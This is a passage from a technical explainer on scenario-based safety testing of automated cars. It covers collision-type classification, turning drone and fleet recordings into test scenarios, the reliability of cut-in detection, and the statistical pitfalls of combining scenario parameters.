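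The types do not overlap, but a small change in the numbers can move a scenario from one type to another. Suppose a car ahead in the next lane is 50 km/h slower than the subject vehicle and drifts towards its lane at 1 m/s. With lanes 3.5 metres wide and cars 1.8 metres wide, the car takes 1.7 seconds to close the sideways gap. If it starts 30 metres ahead, it enters the subject vehicle's path before the subject vehicle reaches it, and the impact is at the front (type B). At 20 metres, the subject vehicle is already beside it when the gap closes, and the impact is at the side (type D).

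In recordings of real traffic, the collision almost never happened, because one of the drivers reacted. Assigning a type therefore requires first calculating the collision that would have occurred. Weber and colleagues consider this calculation vital. They expect criticality measures to be suitable for much of it, and suggest probabilistic methods to allow for uncertainty about the collision.

### Roles for the other vehicles

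A motorway scenario often involves more than two vehicles, and describing each of them fully greatly increases the number of tests. If three vehicles are described by five quantities each and testers try five values for every quantity, there are 30.5 billion concrete scenarios. The number falls to 78,125 if only the challenger is described by all five quantities and the other two vehicles by one each. Weber and colleagues therefore describe the challenger in detail and include another vehicle only if it has a definite role in the scenario.

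In one example, the subject vehicle is doing 100 km/h in the middle of three lanes. Traffic in the right lane is queuing for an exit at 50 km/h. A van in the queue, 40 metres ahead, pulls out into the middle lane without speeding up. A lorry is following ten metres behind the van, and a car in the left lane is level with the subject vehicle.

If the subject vehicle carried on, its front would hit the van after 2.9 seconds. The van started ahead in a neighbouring lane, so this is type B. The car on the left is an action constraint, meaning an object that the subject vehicle would hit if it avoided the challenger in a certain way. It is not a challenger itself, because the subject vehicle will not hit it by staying in its lane. The subject vehicle cannot swerve left, so it has to brake. If it starts at once, constant braking of 2.4 m/s² is enough.

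The lorry makes this harder because it is a dynamic occlusion, an object that blocks the view of the challenger for part of the scenario. If all the vehicles are in the middle of their lanes, a lorry of normal width hides about three quarters of the van's rear from the subject vehicle. A second later, the subject vehicle is closer to the lorry, and more than half of the van would be visible even if the van had not moved sideways. But if the subject vehicle starts braking only then, it has 26 metres left and must brake at 3.7 m/s². The lorry is also an action constraint, because it keeps the subject vehicle from escaping to the right.

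Action constraints come in five kinds: an object in front, an object behind, an object to the side, a complete blockage to the side, and a blockage with a gap large enough to swerve into. For a column of cars in the left lane, the tester would only have to specify the size and position of the gap, and the simulation software would place the cars around it. Zlocki used a slightly different scheme, in which each of the four sides can have an object, a gap or a blockage.

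Treating a vehicle in the left lane as a constraint with only a position and a size leaves out how its driver might react. A real driver might brake to let the subject vehicle in, or might accelerate and close the gap.

Occlusions have to be dynamic because a vehicle that stayed between the subject vehicle and the challenger would also be in the challenger's way. The view clears either because the subject vehicle passes the hiding vehicle, as it does with the lorry, or because the hiding vehicle moves aside. The second case includes a well-known motorway danger, the cut-out. For example, the subject vehicle is following a car in the left lane in dense traffic when the car suddenly changes lanes to avoid a delivery van stopped ahead in that lane. Many catalogues give the cut-out its own type, but in their 2022 report, Weber and colleagues classify it as type A with a dynamic occlusion because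 the stopped van is directly ahead throughout.

Engineers decide whether one vehicle hides another by drawing straight lines on a flat plan from the subject vehicle to the outline of the challenger. The plan does not include the properties of the sensors on board, although a radar, for instance, may detect a hidden vehicle through reflections. Weber and colleagues leave such effects to the test, where a real lorry or a sufficiently detailed simulation should reproduce them.

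### Causes and additional challengers

The van in the example may have pulled out because the car in front of it braked hard. That car belongs in the description too, provided the subject vehicle could perceive it. Weber and colleagues call this a causal chain, in which one object forces a second to react and the reaction makes the second object a challenger. Unlike a constraint or an occlusion, the braking car can make the scenario easier, because a careful driver would notice it and slow down before the van moved.

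This matters for assessing the chauffeur fairly. A test that begins when the van crosses the line measures only how well the chauffeur handles an emergency. If the test includes the braking car and begins a few seconds earlier, a system that anticipates the cut-in can avoid the emergency.

Several objects can also challenge the subject vehicle at once. If a motorcycle were approaching too fast from behind while the van pulled out, the motorcycle would be a type I challenger, and braking for the van would make a collision with the motorcycle worse. Weber and colleagues apply the same scheme to each challenger separately. The timing is difficult, however, because a motorcycle that arrives three seconds later may pose no problem. They leave the possible combinations to later research on recorded traffic.

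A French official document, *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, describes similar roles. It starts from European test scenarios that mostly involve two vehicles, and adds vehicles that hide the others or obstruct the intended manoeuvre.

### Why not use an existing list?

Earlier research projects had drawn up lists of scenarios, mostly from experience. Weber and colleagues object that such lists mix features from different layers, so one situation can fit several entries. Their 2022 report describes a list of twelve that includes driving in a traffic jam, approaching a vehicle ahead, and another vehicle cutting in. A car that cuts in at the end of a jam could fit all three. The challenger rule assigns it one type, based on where the car started and which part of the subject vehicle it would hit.

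Another option was to find the types by unsupervised clustering, in which a computer groups similar recordings without predefined groups. Clustering finds only what the recordings contain, so the data set would have to be extremely large to include every dangerous situation. Even then, it is difficult to prove that each relevant scenario has its own group. According to the 2022 report, people may also be unable to interpret the groups. This would be awkward in an approval procedure, where lawyers and officials also have to understand what the manufacturer tested.

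Although every accident follows from a dangerous situation, accident records are an incomplete source for sorting these situations into types. German accident researchers already use a catalogue of three-digit accident types, but each type describes only one way in which a situation can end. If the driver in the example had swerved left to avoid the van, they would have hit the car in the left lane, and the record of that collision might not mention the van that caused it. Accident records also contain few of the situations that human drivers usually prevent, and an automated car may get into these more often.

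Weber and colleagues still use accident data. Each of their types ends in an imagined crash, which they match with types in the American crash statistics. Engineers can use this match to estimate how frequent and severe the crashes of each type are. The match is loose when more than two vehicles are involved, because a failed attempt to avoid the challenger can end in many kinds of crash.

### What falls outside the nine types

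The framework covers every direction from which another vehicle can hit the car, but it excludes crashes that involve only one vehicle, such as those in which a car loses its grip or leaves the road. This is a serious omission for an automated car. If the chauffeur misreads a lane marking on an empty motorway and hits the guardrail, there is no challenger, so the only category left is uninfluenced driving.

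The types also apply only to objects travelling in the same direction on the same carriageway. A wrong-way driver would fit the geometry of type A, but Weber and colleagues did not design the framework for oncoming traffic, and they left junctions to later projects.

The assumption that the subject vehicle drives straight ahead at constant speed is more of a problem on the motorway itself, because the chauffeur brakes, changes lanes and overtakes. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that some types look different when the subject vehicle manoeuvres. Type G, for instance, is unlikely in normal traffic, since the challenger would have to fall back past the subject vehicle and then hit it from behind. It is more plausible if the subject vehicle is braking or changing lanes.

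The 2022 report fills part of this gap by adding nineteen types for lane changes. The same letters apply, but the challenger's starting position now also depends on the lane the subject vehicle is moving into (the target lane). The challenger may start in the subject vehicle's original lane, in the target lane, beyond the target lane, or on the opposite side of the original lane. A collision counts as a lane-change type only if the subject vehicle's sideways movement causes it. If the challenger would have hit the subject vehicle anyway, one of the original nine types applies.

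On a straight course, type A is the common case of a slower vehicle ahead. During a lane change, type A occurs only if the vehicle ahead moves into the same new lane at almost the same moment. A slower vehicle already in the target lane is the more common danger, and the report classifies it as a variant of type B.

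## How does recorded driving data become logical scenarios?

To turn a type such as the slow cut-in into a logical scenario, engineers need to know at what speeds and distances drivers cut in, and how often. PEGASUS built a database to extract those numbers from recordings. *Database Approach for the Sign-Off Process of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Pütz, Zlocki et al., 2017) describes a seven-step processing chain.

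1. The owner of a recording converts it into a common format.
2. The database indexes the files, checks their format and assigns access rights.
3. Software calculates signals that no sensor measured directly, such as the time left before a collision.
4. It estimates, for every moment, how likely it is that the recording shows each type of scenario.
5. It cuts out the matching stretches as snippets, which are short slices containing one scenario each.
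6. It assigns each snippet to a logical scenario and adds the snippet's values to that scenario's distributions.
7. It selects combinations of values and stores them as test specifications.

### What each source can show

This doesn't require recordings of automated cars. Pütz and colleagues mainly wanted everyday driving situations that an ADS would also have to handle, and they planned to collect them from field tests, studies of ordinary driving, accident databases, simulators and experts. Zlocki compared what these sources contribute, and *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) compared ways of measuring traffic on the road. The table combines the main points of both comparisons.

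| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Field tests with the automated system switched on | How often scenarios occur around an automated car | How a human driver would have coped |
| Naturalistic driving studies, in which volunteers drive cars with recording equipment | How often scenarios occur in human traffic, and how people handle them | Much of what happens beside and behind the car |
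| Accident databases | How human driving fails | Most of what led up to the crash, and all the similar situations that ended well |
| Driving simulators and proving grounds | How people react to a chosen danger | How often that danger occurs |
| Traffic simulation | What is physically possible | How often it occurs, and how real people react |
| Roadside sensors | All the traffic on one stretch, in most weather | Other roads, and vehicles hidden behind others |
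| Drones | All the traffic on one stretch, with almost nothing hidden | Night, bad weather and long journeys |

Studies of ordinary driving record few crashes because crashes are rare. The European study euroFOT, which ended in 2012, collected more than 35 million kilometres from about 1,200 drivers. That is about 6 per cent of the average distance between fatal accidents on German motorways. Accident databases contain crashes but not how often drivers do the same things safely. If a database lists fifty crashes after cut-ins, for example, nobody can estimate the risk of a cut-in without knowing whether drivers cut in 50,000 or 50 million times over the same period.

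Driving simulators can also reveal dangers that arise only because a machine drives, which PEGASUS called automation risks. One example is mode confusion, when a driver is mistaken about whether the system or the human is in control. Records of purely human driving can't contain this, but a volunteer in a simulator may well experience it. Pütz and colleagues also expected automated cars to create new scenarios as they became common, so they wanted the partners to keep updating the database.

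### Filming the motorway from a drone

Test cars with sensors on the roof affect the traffic they record, because other drivers notice them. Roadside sensors can also affect traffic, since drivers may mistake them for speed cameras. Ordinary cars attract no attention, but their sensors detect less, and other vehicles block the view.

Krajewski and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University wanted a recording method that left drivers' behaviour unchanged, captured the road, captured every movement accurately, took little effort, and worked at any place and time. Every existing method failed at least one of these five requirements, so they flew a camera drone beside the motorway, at a height where drivers would hardly notice it.

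The highD dataset comes from 60 recordings, averaging 17 minutes each, filmed at six sites around Cologne in 2017 and 2018. A neural network marked the pixels that belonged to vehicles, and a tracking program joined the results from successive images into paths. On test images, the network found about 99 per cent of the vehicles and located them to within 3 centimetres on average. The dataset contains 110,000 vehicles, 45,000 kilometres of driving and 5,600 complete lane changes. Each hour of filming captured about 2,700 kilometres of driving because the camera recorded every vehicle in both directions.

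Those kilometres are made up of very short stretches of driving. Each recording covers about 420 metres of road, and half the vehicles were in view for less than 13.6 seconds. The drone can show a van pulling out, but not the traffic half a kilometre ahead that made it do so. It flew only in sunny, windless weather between 8 am and 5 pm, so highD has no rainfall values for the traffic-jam example. *The ConScenD Dataset* (Tenbrock, König et al., 2021) uses highD to build test scenarios for slow motorway traffic and reports that highD contains no crashes and hardly any stationary obstacles.

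highD does meet the first four requirements better than most alternatives, and Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that it falls short on the fifth. Cars that record in the rain and at night still have to supply the rest.

### Converting recordings into one format

Two companies can record the same manoeuvre in ways that a computer cannot compare. In the highD files, the vertical coordinate increases down the image, so a lane change to the driver's left lowers the coordinate of a car heading towards the right of the image and raises that of a car going the other way. Many test cars instead use coordinates fixed to the vehicle, with positive values always on its left. Companies may also measure distance differently. If two 4.5-metre cars are 40 metres apart from bumper to bumper, a company that measures between their centres will report 44.5 metres.

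PEGASUS left the conversion to the data owners because each company's raw data needed different processing. According to Zlocki, a definition in JSON, a widely used text format, specified the signals every dataset had to contain. The owners then uploaded their data as Mat or HDF5 files, two formats for large sets of measurements. Each dataset had separate access rights, so competitors could use one database without showing each other all their data.

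Bosch's experience suggests that the first step took a lot of work. The project wanted a small sample early to test the database, but Bosch's planned fleet was not ready. Speh and colleagues report that the company instead used recordings from its Tesla Model S test cars. These were in the file format of ROS, a software framework for robots, so Bosch wrote a converter and fka checked the output. The camera signals were also encoded. To decode them, the engineers had to play back each recording in real time while saving the result to a second file, so an hour of driving took at least an hour to decode.

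The fleet of ten Volkswagen Golfs began its endurance runs in the first quarter of 2019, a few months before the project ended. It recorded in a different format, MF4, so Bosch had to write a second converter. PEGASUS needed only motorway data, but the Golfs also drove in towns and on country roads, so staff watched the videos to find and list the motorway trips. Software then converted the listed files.

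The staff also searched the recordings by hand for vehicles cutting in and out, although the database was supposed to do this automatically in step 4. By the end of the project, Bosch had uploaded 16,500 kilometres of data. It continued to review and convert the data it had promised, which Speh and colleagues put at 23,500 kilometres.

Each Golf had one radar and one camera, both facing forwards. Bosch had hoped to supply data from cars with more sensors but could not do so in time. Because the Golfs recorded nothing behind them, their kilometres cannot contribute to the three types in which a challenger hits the subject vehicle from behind. For those types, the database has to treat the kilometres as unobserved, rather than as distance in which no such scenario occurred.

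### One cut-in through steps 3 to 6

Suppose one of these Golfs is driving in the middle lane at 32 m/s (115 km/h). A car 40 metres ahead in the right lane starts to move left. The radar measures a relative speed of minus 8 m/s, and adding the Golf's speed gives 24 m/s (86 km/h) for the other car. One second later, the Golf's driver brakes at 2 m/s², and after another four seconds the Golf is 16 metres behind the other car and travelling at the same speed as it.

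In step 3, the software adds the derived signals. Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their present speeds:

TTC = d / (v_rear − v_front)

Here d is the gap between the vehicles, and v_rear and v_front are their speeds. When the cut-in begins, TTC is 40 / 8 = 5 seconds. It falls to 4 seconds just before the Golf brakes, then rises again. If the rear vehicle is not faster, the gap is not closing, so TTC has no finite value.

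This makes TTC a poor measure of tailgating. A car driving ten metres behind another at the same speed has no TTC, yet its driver could not react in time if the car ahead braked hard. Engineers therefore also use time headway, the gap divided by the rear car's speed. In the example, headway falls from 1.25 seconds to 0.67. Krajewski and colleagues searched highD for low values of either measure and found that tailgating and risky lane changes caused most of the critical cases.

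Step 4 adds a likelihood for each scenario type at every moment. As the other car drifts towards the line, the likelihood of a slow cut-in should rise and that of uninfluenced driving should fall. Pütz and colleagues do not give a formula for these likelihoods. The imagined collision determines the scenario type. Without braking, the front of the Golf would have reached the other car after five seconds, by which time that car would have been in the middle lane.

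The software then cuts out a snippet of a few seconds and calculates performance indicators, such as the smallest gap (16 metres), the lowest time to collision (4 seconds) and the hardest braking (2 m/s²). It does this even for accident data that arrives as a short clip, so that every snippet has the same form.

In step 6, the snippet is grouped with the other slow cut-ins, and each of its values, such as the two speeds and the 40-metre gap, is added to a distribution. This requires the scenario types to exist already. In *Clustering of the Scenario Space for the Assessment of Automated Driving*, Kerber, Wagner and colleagues instead defined a measure of how different two motorway snippets are and had a computer group the snippets by it.

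The distributions need care because the values depend on each other. Tenbrock and colleagues extracted 136 cut-ins from highD in which the car behind was travelling at 70 km/h or less. Its headway was most often between one and two seconds, but eight cut-ins began less than five metres ahead of it. A tester who draws gaps and speeds separately from a large database might combine a five-metre gap from a traffic jam with a speed of 130 km/h. That combination may never occur on the road, so the database also has to record which values occur together.

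How engineers choose snippets can also distort a distribution. Tenbrock and colleagues kept only lane changes that began and ended within the drone's view, because they needed the speeds at both ends. On a 420-metre stretch, a lane change 100 metres long fits if it begins in the first 320 metres, but one 200 metres long has to begin in the first 220 metres. If both are equally common on the road, the shorter one will appear about 1.5 times as often in the data. Engineers can correct for this by giving longer lane changes more weight, if they know the length of the filmed stretch.

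### How reliably does software find cut-ins?

An error in steps 4 and 5 affects every later step, because a cut-in that the software misses never reaches the distributions. *Real-World Scenario Mining for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Manders and colleagues, 2020) tested a method on four hours of driving by a car with three radars and a camera. The software first tags what each vehicle is doing at every moment, such as "changing lane left" or "in front", then looks for a fixed sequence of tags. In a cut-in, the recording car stays in its lane while another vehicle changes lanes and, during that change, becomes the vehicle directly ahead.

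The software found 33 of the 36 cut-ins and reported three that had not happened. With so few cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 98 per cent. The total of 36 was right because the misses and false reports cancelled out, but the parameter distributions could still be wrong. One of the missed cars was hidden behind another vehicle, and the other two came out of the sensors' blind spot beside the car. Cars coming out of the blind spot tend to cut in at short range, so the software is likely to miss the most dangerous cases more often than the harmless ones. The three false reports came from inaccurate measurements of the lane lines.

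A drone has no blind spot of this kind, but the software that searches its recordings still makes mistakes. In *Chat2Scenario*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used a language model to translate a written description into lanes and manoeuvres, and fixed rules to search highD for them. To check the results, they labelled one 27-minute recording by hand. The program found 248 of the 287 cut-ins and reported 23 false ones, so its total of 271 was about 6 per cent too low.

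Differences in definition can have a much larger effect. Krajewski and colleagues extracted 850 cut-ins from all 60 recordings, only three times as many as Zhao and colleagues counted in one. Traffic in that recording may have been unusually dense, but the two groups also defined cut-ins differently. Krajewski and colleagues included only cars that came from the right and completed the lane change in view. A figure for cut-ins per kilometre therefore can't be interpreted without the definition used, which is one reason Pütz and colleagues wanted all partners to develop the algorithms together.

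Curves and junctions can also cause the software to misidentify events. Reichenbächer, Rasch and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Scenarios in Field Data to Enable Validation of Highly Automated Driving*, used sensor data from Mercedes-Benz production cars. The sensors assign vehicles to lanes by how far they are to the left or right, without accounting for the course of the road. In a curve with a radius of 900 metres, the road 80 metres ahead has shifted sideways by 3.6 metres, about the width of a lane. A car overtaking on the outside of the curve can then appear to be directly ahead, and the software registers a change of lead vehicle that never took place. The researchers found no errors in detecting such changes, but they tested only straight roads. *Automatic lane change scenario extraction and generation of scenarios in OpenX format*, a paper from 2022, reports a method that found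 all twelve cut-ins in a small test but also counted two cars joining from a side road as cut-ins.

Rules are still among the most common ways of finding scenarios, according to *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues, 2026). Engineers can read a rule and see why it selected a snippet, which is harder with a trained model. In *RefAV*, Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2025) tested general models that interpret both images and text on this task. They wrote 10,000 descriptions of traffic situations and used the models to search 1,000 recordings for matches, but the models available then performed poorly without adaptation.

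Ramdhan and colleagues combine the two approaches. An AI model answers set questions about the camera images, such as whether the road is wet, and the method then uses fixed logical rules to search these answers together with the vehicles' movements. Compared with human labels, the model scored 0.94 for weather and 0.98 for the road surface, on a scale where 1 means no errors. The method could add weather information to older databases, which often contain precise movements for layer 4 but little about the weather in layer 5.

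### Choosing what to test

To help turn a database of thousands of cut-ins into a test plan, step 7 adds three ratings that carmakers already use in functional safety, the discipline concerned with faults in a car's electronics. The ratings are exposure, severity (how much harm a crash would do) and controllability (how well a driver can prevent the crash). PEGASUS used the human driver as the reference for controllability.

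The recorded cut-in would probably not rank high. Without braking, the vehicles would have collided at a speed difference of 29 km/h, but a human driver prevented this by braking gently. If the initial gap had been 10 metres instead of 40, a driver with a one-second reaction time would have had 2 metres left and needed to brake at 16 m/s², which is impossible. Such a cut-in is rarer, but testers learn more from it because a system that reacts faster than a person might still avoid the crash.

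Pütz and colleagues do not say how to weigh the three ratings against each other. A plan that emphasises exposure will contain mostly easy cases, while one that emphasises severity may contain cases that rarely occur. The selection also depends on the ODD, since a system that never exceeds 60 km/h does not need tests at 130 km/h.

### Letting the tested car change the outcome

The Golf's radar recorded gaps, not positions on the road. If a simulator reproduced those gaps, the other car would be 16 metres ahead after five seconds whatever the tested car did. Even a system that never braked would pass, because the other car would speed up to keep the recorded distance. Pütz and colleagues therefore convert relative distances into absolute trajectories. In the cut-in, the other car's position at each moment is the Golf's position plus the gap.

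| Time | Speed of the Golf | Position of the Golf | Recorded gap | Position of the other car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 32 m/s | 0 m | 40 m | 40 m |
| 1 s | 32 m/s | 32 m | 32 m | 64 m |
| 3 s | 28 m/s | 92 m | 20 m | 112 m |
| 5 s | 24 m/s | 144 m | 16 m | 160 m |

The other car advances 24 metres every second, and its path no longer depends on the Golf's braking, so engineers can replace the Golf with the tested car. If the tested car does not react, it hits the other car after exactly five seconds. If it brakes at 3 m/s² after one second, the gap never falls below 21 metres. If it brakes equally hard but only after four seconds, it still hits the other car, at a relative speed of 14 km/h.

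The test is now fair to the system but less realistic in another way, because the other driver no longer reacts to anything. A real driver might abandon the lane change on noticing a fast car close behind. Groh, Wagner and colleagues use this arrangement in the simulations they describe in *Verification*, a PEGASUS poster. Every other vehicle follows a fixed path, and only the tested system is free after the start.

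The tested car's own behaviour can also remove the danger from a recorded scenario. Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, ran a cut-in from the highD dataset against Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. The other car began to cut in 7 metres ahead in the recording but about 36 metres ahead in the simulation, because Apollo had slowed down when it detected the car. Slowing down may have been good driving, but it meant that the run did not show how Apollo handles a gap of 7 metres.

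Tenbrock and colleagues avoid part of this problem by starting the lane change at a set distance instead of a set time. They also begin each simulation five seconds early so that the tested system can settle. In the example, the gap closes by 8 metres per second, so the simulation would start with the cars 80 metres apart, and the other car would pull out when the gap reached 40 metres. If the tested car matched the other car's speed before then, the gap would stop shrinking and the cut-in would never happen. Testers would have to record the scenario as avoided rather than passed.

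Converting recorded driving into simulations loses some detail. Tenbrock and colleagues replaced each recorded lane change with a smooth, symmetrical curve, which differed from the real path by 0.40 metres on average. The simulated lane changes also tended to be slightly less aggressive than the real ones, which makes the test a little too easy.

### Simulation, proving ground and road

The database exports its test specifications in the OpenSCENARIO format, which many simulators can read directly. In the test concept Steininger presented, simulation covers all the logical scenarios and varies their parameters automatically to search for the worst cases.

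In the cut-in with the same two speeds, a system that reacts after one second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs a gap of at least 12 metres to pass. The gap shrinks by 8 metres before the brakes act and by another 4 during braking. If the system reacts in half a second, the border between passing and failing moves to 8 metres. Testers who know this can concentrate their runs on gaps of around 8 to 12 metres and do fewer with gaps of 40.

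A border found only in simulation may be wrong. Groh and colleagues consider it impossible to validate a simulator as a whole, so they compare it with reality one scenario at a time. They record a real drive with the system on board, rebuild the scenario in the simulator, and run the same software in it. By comparing the two runs, they found ghost objects (things the sensors reported that were not there) and real objects the sensors had missed. They also found that the software behaved better in simulation because it received cleaner information than real sensors provide. Once the real and simulated runs of a scenario agree well enough, they use the simulator to run variations of it.

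Proving-ground tests cover selected scenarios, including the critical cases from simulation and tests that regulations or consumer ratings prescribe. Steininger showed two cut-in tests. In one, a robot-controlled car moved into the tested car's lane. The other used a soft dummy car that the tested car could hit without much damage. Pütz and colleagues prefer a driving simulator for studying how a driver takes over from the system, and use the proving ground where the car's physical behaviour matters.

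Even a proving ground only imitates real conditions. Speh and colleagues point out that wetting the track tests only how spray affects the sensors, and they suggest imitating rain with overhead agricultural irrigation equipment. A cheap wooden tunnel cannot stand in for a real one because the radar does not detect it. Snow and a low sun are hard to produce artificially, so the track has to be open early and late in the day for tests with a low sun.

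Steininger's concept sets guidelines for the route, weather and time of day of test drives on public roads, but does not tie the drives to the list of logical scenarios. Testers add unexpected situations from these drives to the database. They can also replay the recorded data in the simulator to see whether a changed version of the software would have handled them better.

An unexpected event that resembles a known type, such as a cut-in at an unusually short distance, goes through the seven steps like any other recording and extends a distribution. If an event matches none of the known types, the software will not extract it, because step 5 cuts out only what step 4 has recognised. Somebody in the car or at a screen has to notice it and decide that the list of types needs another entry.

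## How are scenarios produced that nobody has recorded?

Recordings contain only what has already happened in front of a sensor. The highD drone videos, for example, contain no lane changes in the rain. Engineers can create missing cases by recombining material from different recordings. They can also write down how roads and traffic work and have a computer derive possible scenes from this knowledge.

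*1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers call almost anything in this area "scenario generation", and suggests narrower terms. Scenario exploration picks values within the ranges of a logical scenario. Scenario alteration changes one concrete scenario until it meets some goal, such as a near miss, even if the result no longer fits the original logical scenario. The survey reserves "scenario generation" for methods that create new content, such as an extra vehicle or a different order of events.

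### What PEGASUS built and what it announced

In these terms, PEGASUS's automatic search for critical cases in simulation was scenario exploration, because it varied the values within a logical scenario. In the test concept that PEGASUS presented in 2018, the exposure of the parameters is also an input to the simulation.

It is much less clear whether the project also combined the traffic from one recording with the road or weather from another. In 2019, Zlocki showed a diagram of the database with a stage called "Generation of complete scenario space" between storage and output, but his slides do not explain how it works. Zlocki and Weber's 2020 talk for the European trial L3Pilot, *Testing framework for Automated Driving*, shows the same stage, also without a method. Pütz and colleagues describe how the database pools values and selects combinations of them, but do not mention exchanging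 whole layers. On this evidence, PEGASUS varied the numbers within known scenario types and only announced the wider generation of scenarios.

The missing stage matters for Zlocki and Weber's argument for a database. They say that tests derived from a list of functions cannot reveal unknown dangerous conditions, and they offer scenarios from data as the remedy. But recorded data can reveal a condition only if it occurred during recording. Years later, Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein (2024) still described generating scenarios at scale as a subject of current research in *scenario.center*.

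### New values for a known scenario

Suppose a database holds two cut-ins. In one, a car pulls in 12 metres ahead of the subject vehicle, which is closing the gap at 2 m/s. In the other, the gap is 40 metres and closes at 8 m/s. The times to collision are 6 and 5 seconds, so neither case is difficult. If a tester combines the short gap with the high closing speed, the result is an emergency that neither recording contains, with a time to collision of 1.5 seconds.

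A logical scenario with ten quantities has too many such combinations to try all of them, so most methods search for the dangerous ones. Schütt and colleagues list evolutionary algorithms, which keep and vary the most critical scenarios found so far, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which changes lead to danger. To save time, Abdessalem and colleagues replaced the simulator with models that predict its results, such as the smallest distance between the car and a pedestrian.

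None of these searches is guaranteed to find the most critical scenario in the ranges. Testing evenly spaced values doesn't guarantee it either. According to the survey, Mori and colleagues found that a neural network for perception can fail at isolated points between the tested values. A finer grid reduced the error, but only down to a certain spacing.

A search that maximises danger tends to produce combinations of values that may never occur on the road, such as a five-metre gap at 130 km/h, unless the tester supplies some information about which values occur together.

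### Putting recorded traffic on another road

Exchanging layers produces new scenarios much faster than exchanging single values. Suppose a database contains fifty stretches of road, forty manoeuvres and ten weather conditions. They make 50 × 40 × 10 = 20,000 combinations. Fifty recordings could include every road, manoeuvre and weather condition at least once, leaving 19,950 combinations that nobody has recorded.

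At ten seconds each, one computer would finish all the combinations from the fifty recordings in 56 hours. If testers also try five gaps and five speeds in each combination, the work takes 58 days on one computer, or less than a day on a hundred.

To move recorded traffic onto a different road, engineers have to describe each vehicle's position by how far along the lane it is and how far it is from the lane's centre. Otherwise, a path recorded on a straight motorway would run off the road at the first bend. With positions described this way, engineers can reproduce a cut-in from a straight road on a curve.

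Even then, the result may be physically impossible. A car taking a curve with a radius of 700 metres at 30 m/s (108 km/h) has a sideways acceleration of 30²/700, or 1.3 m/s², which is comfortable. On a slip road with a radius of 80 metres, the same speed would require 11 m/s². Ordinary tyres cannot provide that, so a real driver would have slowed down before the curve.

If a tester adds rain to a cut-in from highD, the simulator can make the road slippery and reduce the range of the sensors, but the other drivers still behave as they did when they were recorded in sunshine. Real drivers may leave larger gaps in the rain, or may misjudge a gap because spray hides the car behind them. The six-layer model describes traffic (layer 4) and weather (layer 5) separately, but traffic depends on the weather.

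### When independence gives the wrong answer

The easiest way to estimate how often a new combination would occur is to multiply the shares of its parts, but this is reliable only if the parts are independent. Suppose 10 per cent of cut-ins happen in rain and 20 per cent have a short gap. Multiplying gives an estimate of 2 per cent for cut-ins with both. If drivers are more careful in the rain, and only 5 per cent of rainy cut-ins have a short gap, the true share is 0.5 per cent, a quarter of the estimate.

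| Out of 10,000 cut-ins | If rain and gap are independent | If 5% of rainy cut-ins have a short gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, short gap | 200 | 50 |
| Rain, longer gap | 800 | 950 |
| Dry, short gap | 1,800 | 1,950 |
| Dry, longer gap | 7,200 | 7,050 |

Both columns contain 1,000 cut-ins in rain and 2,000 with a short gap, so a database that stores only those two totals would contain the same values for both columns.

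The error does little harm if the purpose is to find faults, because a system that cannot handle a short gap in the rain has a fault whether this happens 50 times or 200. But the error is serious for a risk estimate. If the system crashes in 1 per cent of rainy cut-ins with a short gap and in 0.01 per cent of all others, assuming independence gives about 3.0 crashes in 10,000 cut-ins, while the true figure is 1.5.

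The estimate can just as easily be too optimistic, which may be harder to accept than excessive pessimism. If spray makes drivers misjudge the gap, so that 40 per cent of cut-ins in rain are short, there will be 5.0 crashes, but the same calculation will still predict 3.0. Nobody can know the direction of the error without recordings that contain both the rain and the gap.

### Keeping related values together

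The safest method is to take all the values from one recorded snippet and change each slightly. A recorded gap of 12 metres with a closing speed of 2 m/s might become 11 metres and 2.2 m/s. The result is plausible because it stays close to a real event, but this also means it will never be very new.

Another remedy is to count combinations instead of single values, which gives a joint distribution but needs a lot of data. If 0.5 per cent of cut-ins are both rainy and short, a collection of 850, as many as the highD team extracted, would contain about four of them. Four cases give very little information about speeds and braking, and every further quantity divides the data again.

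Statisticians need less data if they use a copula, a function that describes how several quantities vary together separately from how each one is distributed. Engineers replace every recorded value with its rank, so that the shortest gap ranks lowest and the longest ranks highest. They then estimate how the ranks are related, draw new sets of ranks that are related in the same way, and convert them back into metres and metres per second. For ten quantities, the most common kind of copula needs only 45 correlations, one for each pair. However, it treats the most extreme values, which matter most to testers, as nearly unrelated. If very short gaps and very high speeds tend to occur together, it will produce too few scenarios that combine them.

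Engineers can also use what they know about causes. They might assume that weather affects speed and that speed affects the gap, but that weather has no other effect on the gap. With ten weather states, five speeds and five gaps, they then need 75 probabilities for these two links instead of one for each of the 250 combinations. This reduction depends on the assumption, and the spray example shows how it could be wrong.

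Sometimes a scenario combines details from sources that recorded different events. *Validating automated driving systems by using scenario-based testing* (2022) proposes a way to join police accident records to videos of ordinary traffic. The records and videos share some variables, such as the accident type, the kind of collision and what the road users did wrong. Statistical matching pairs cases that match on these variables, so that one entry has details from both sources.

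In its basic form, however, statistical matching assumes that, within each group of matching cases, the details found in only one source are unrelated to those found only in the other. If only the police recorded the rain and only the videos show the gaps, matching by accident type would spread the short gaps evenly over wet and dry cases of that type. Matching therefore reduces the independence problem but does not remove it. The paper left the method's practical use and a test of its validity to later studies.

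DGITM, a directorate of the French transport ministry, also plans to combine descriptors after it has collected scenarios from system design, accidents, risk analyses and driving (DGITM, 2022). Any such scheme needs filters that discard impossible combinations. A filter can easily check the sideways acceleration on the slip road, which depends only on speed and radius.

Filters on behaviour are riskier. A rule that nobody drives faster than 100 km/h in heavy rain would make a scenario set look more realistic, but it would remove the few drivers who do, and they are the ones a tester should worry about. A filter also cannot correct estimates of how often scenarios occur. A short gap in the rain is possible, so the filter keeps it, and its estimated share remains 2 per cent.

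### How an ontology draws conclusions

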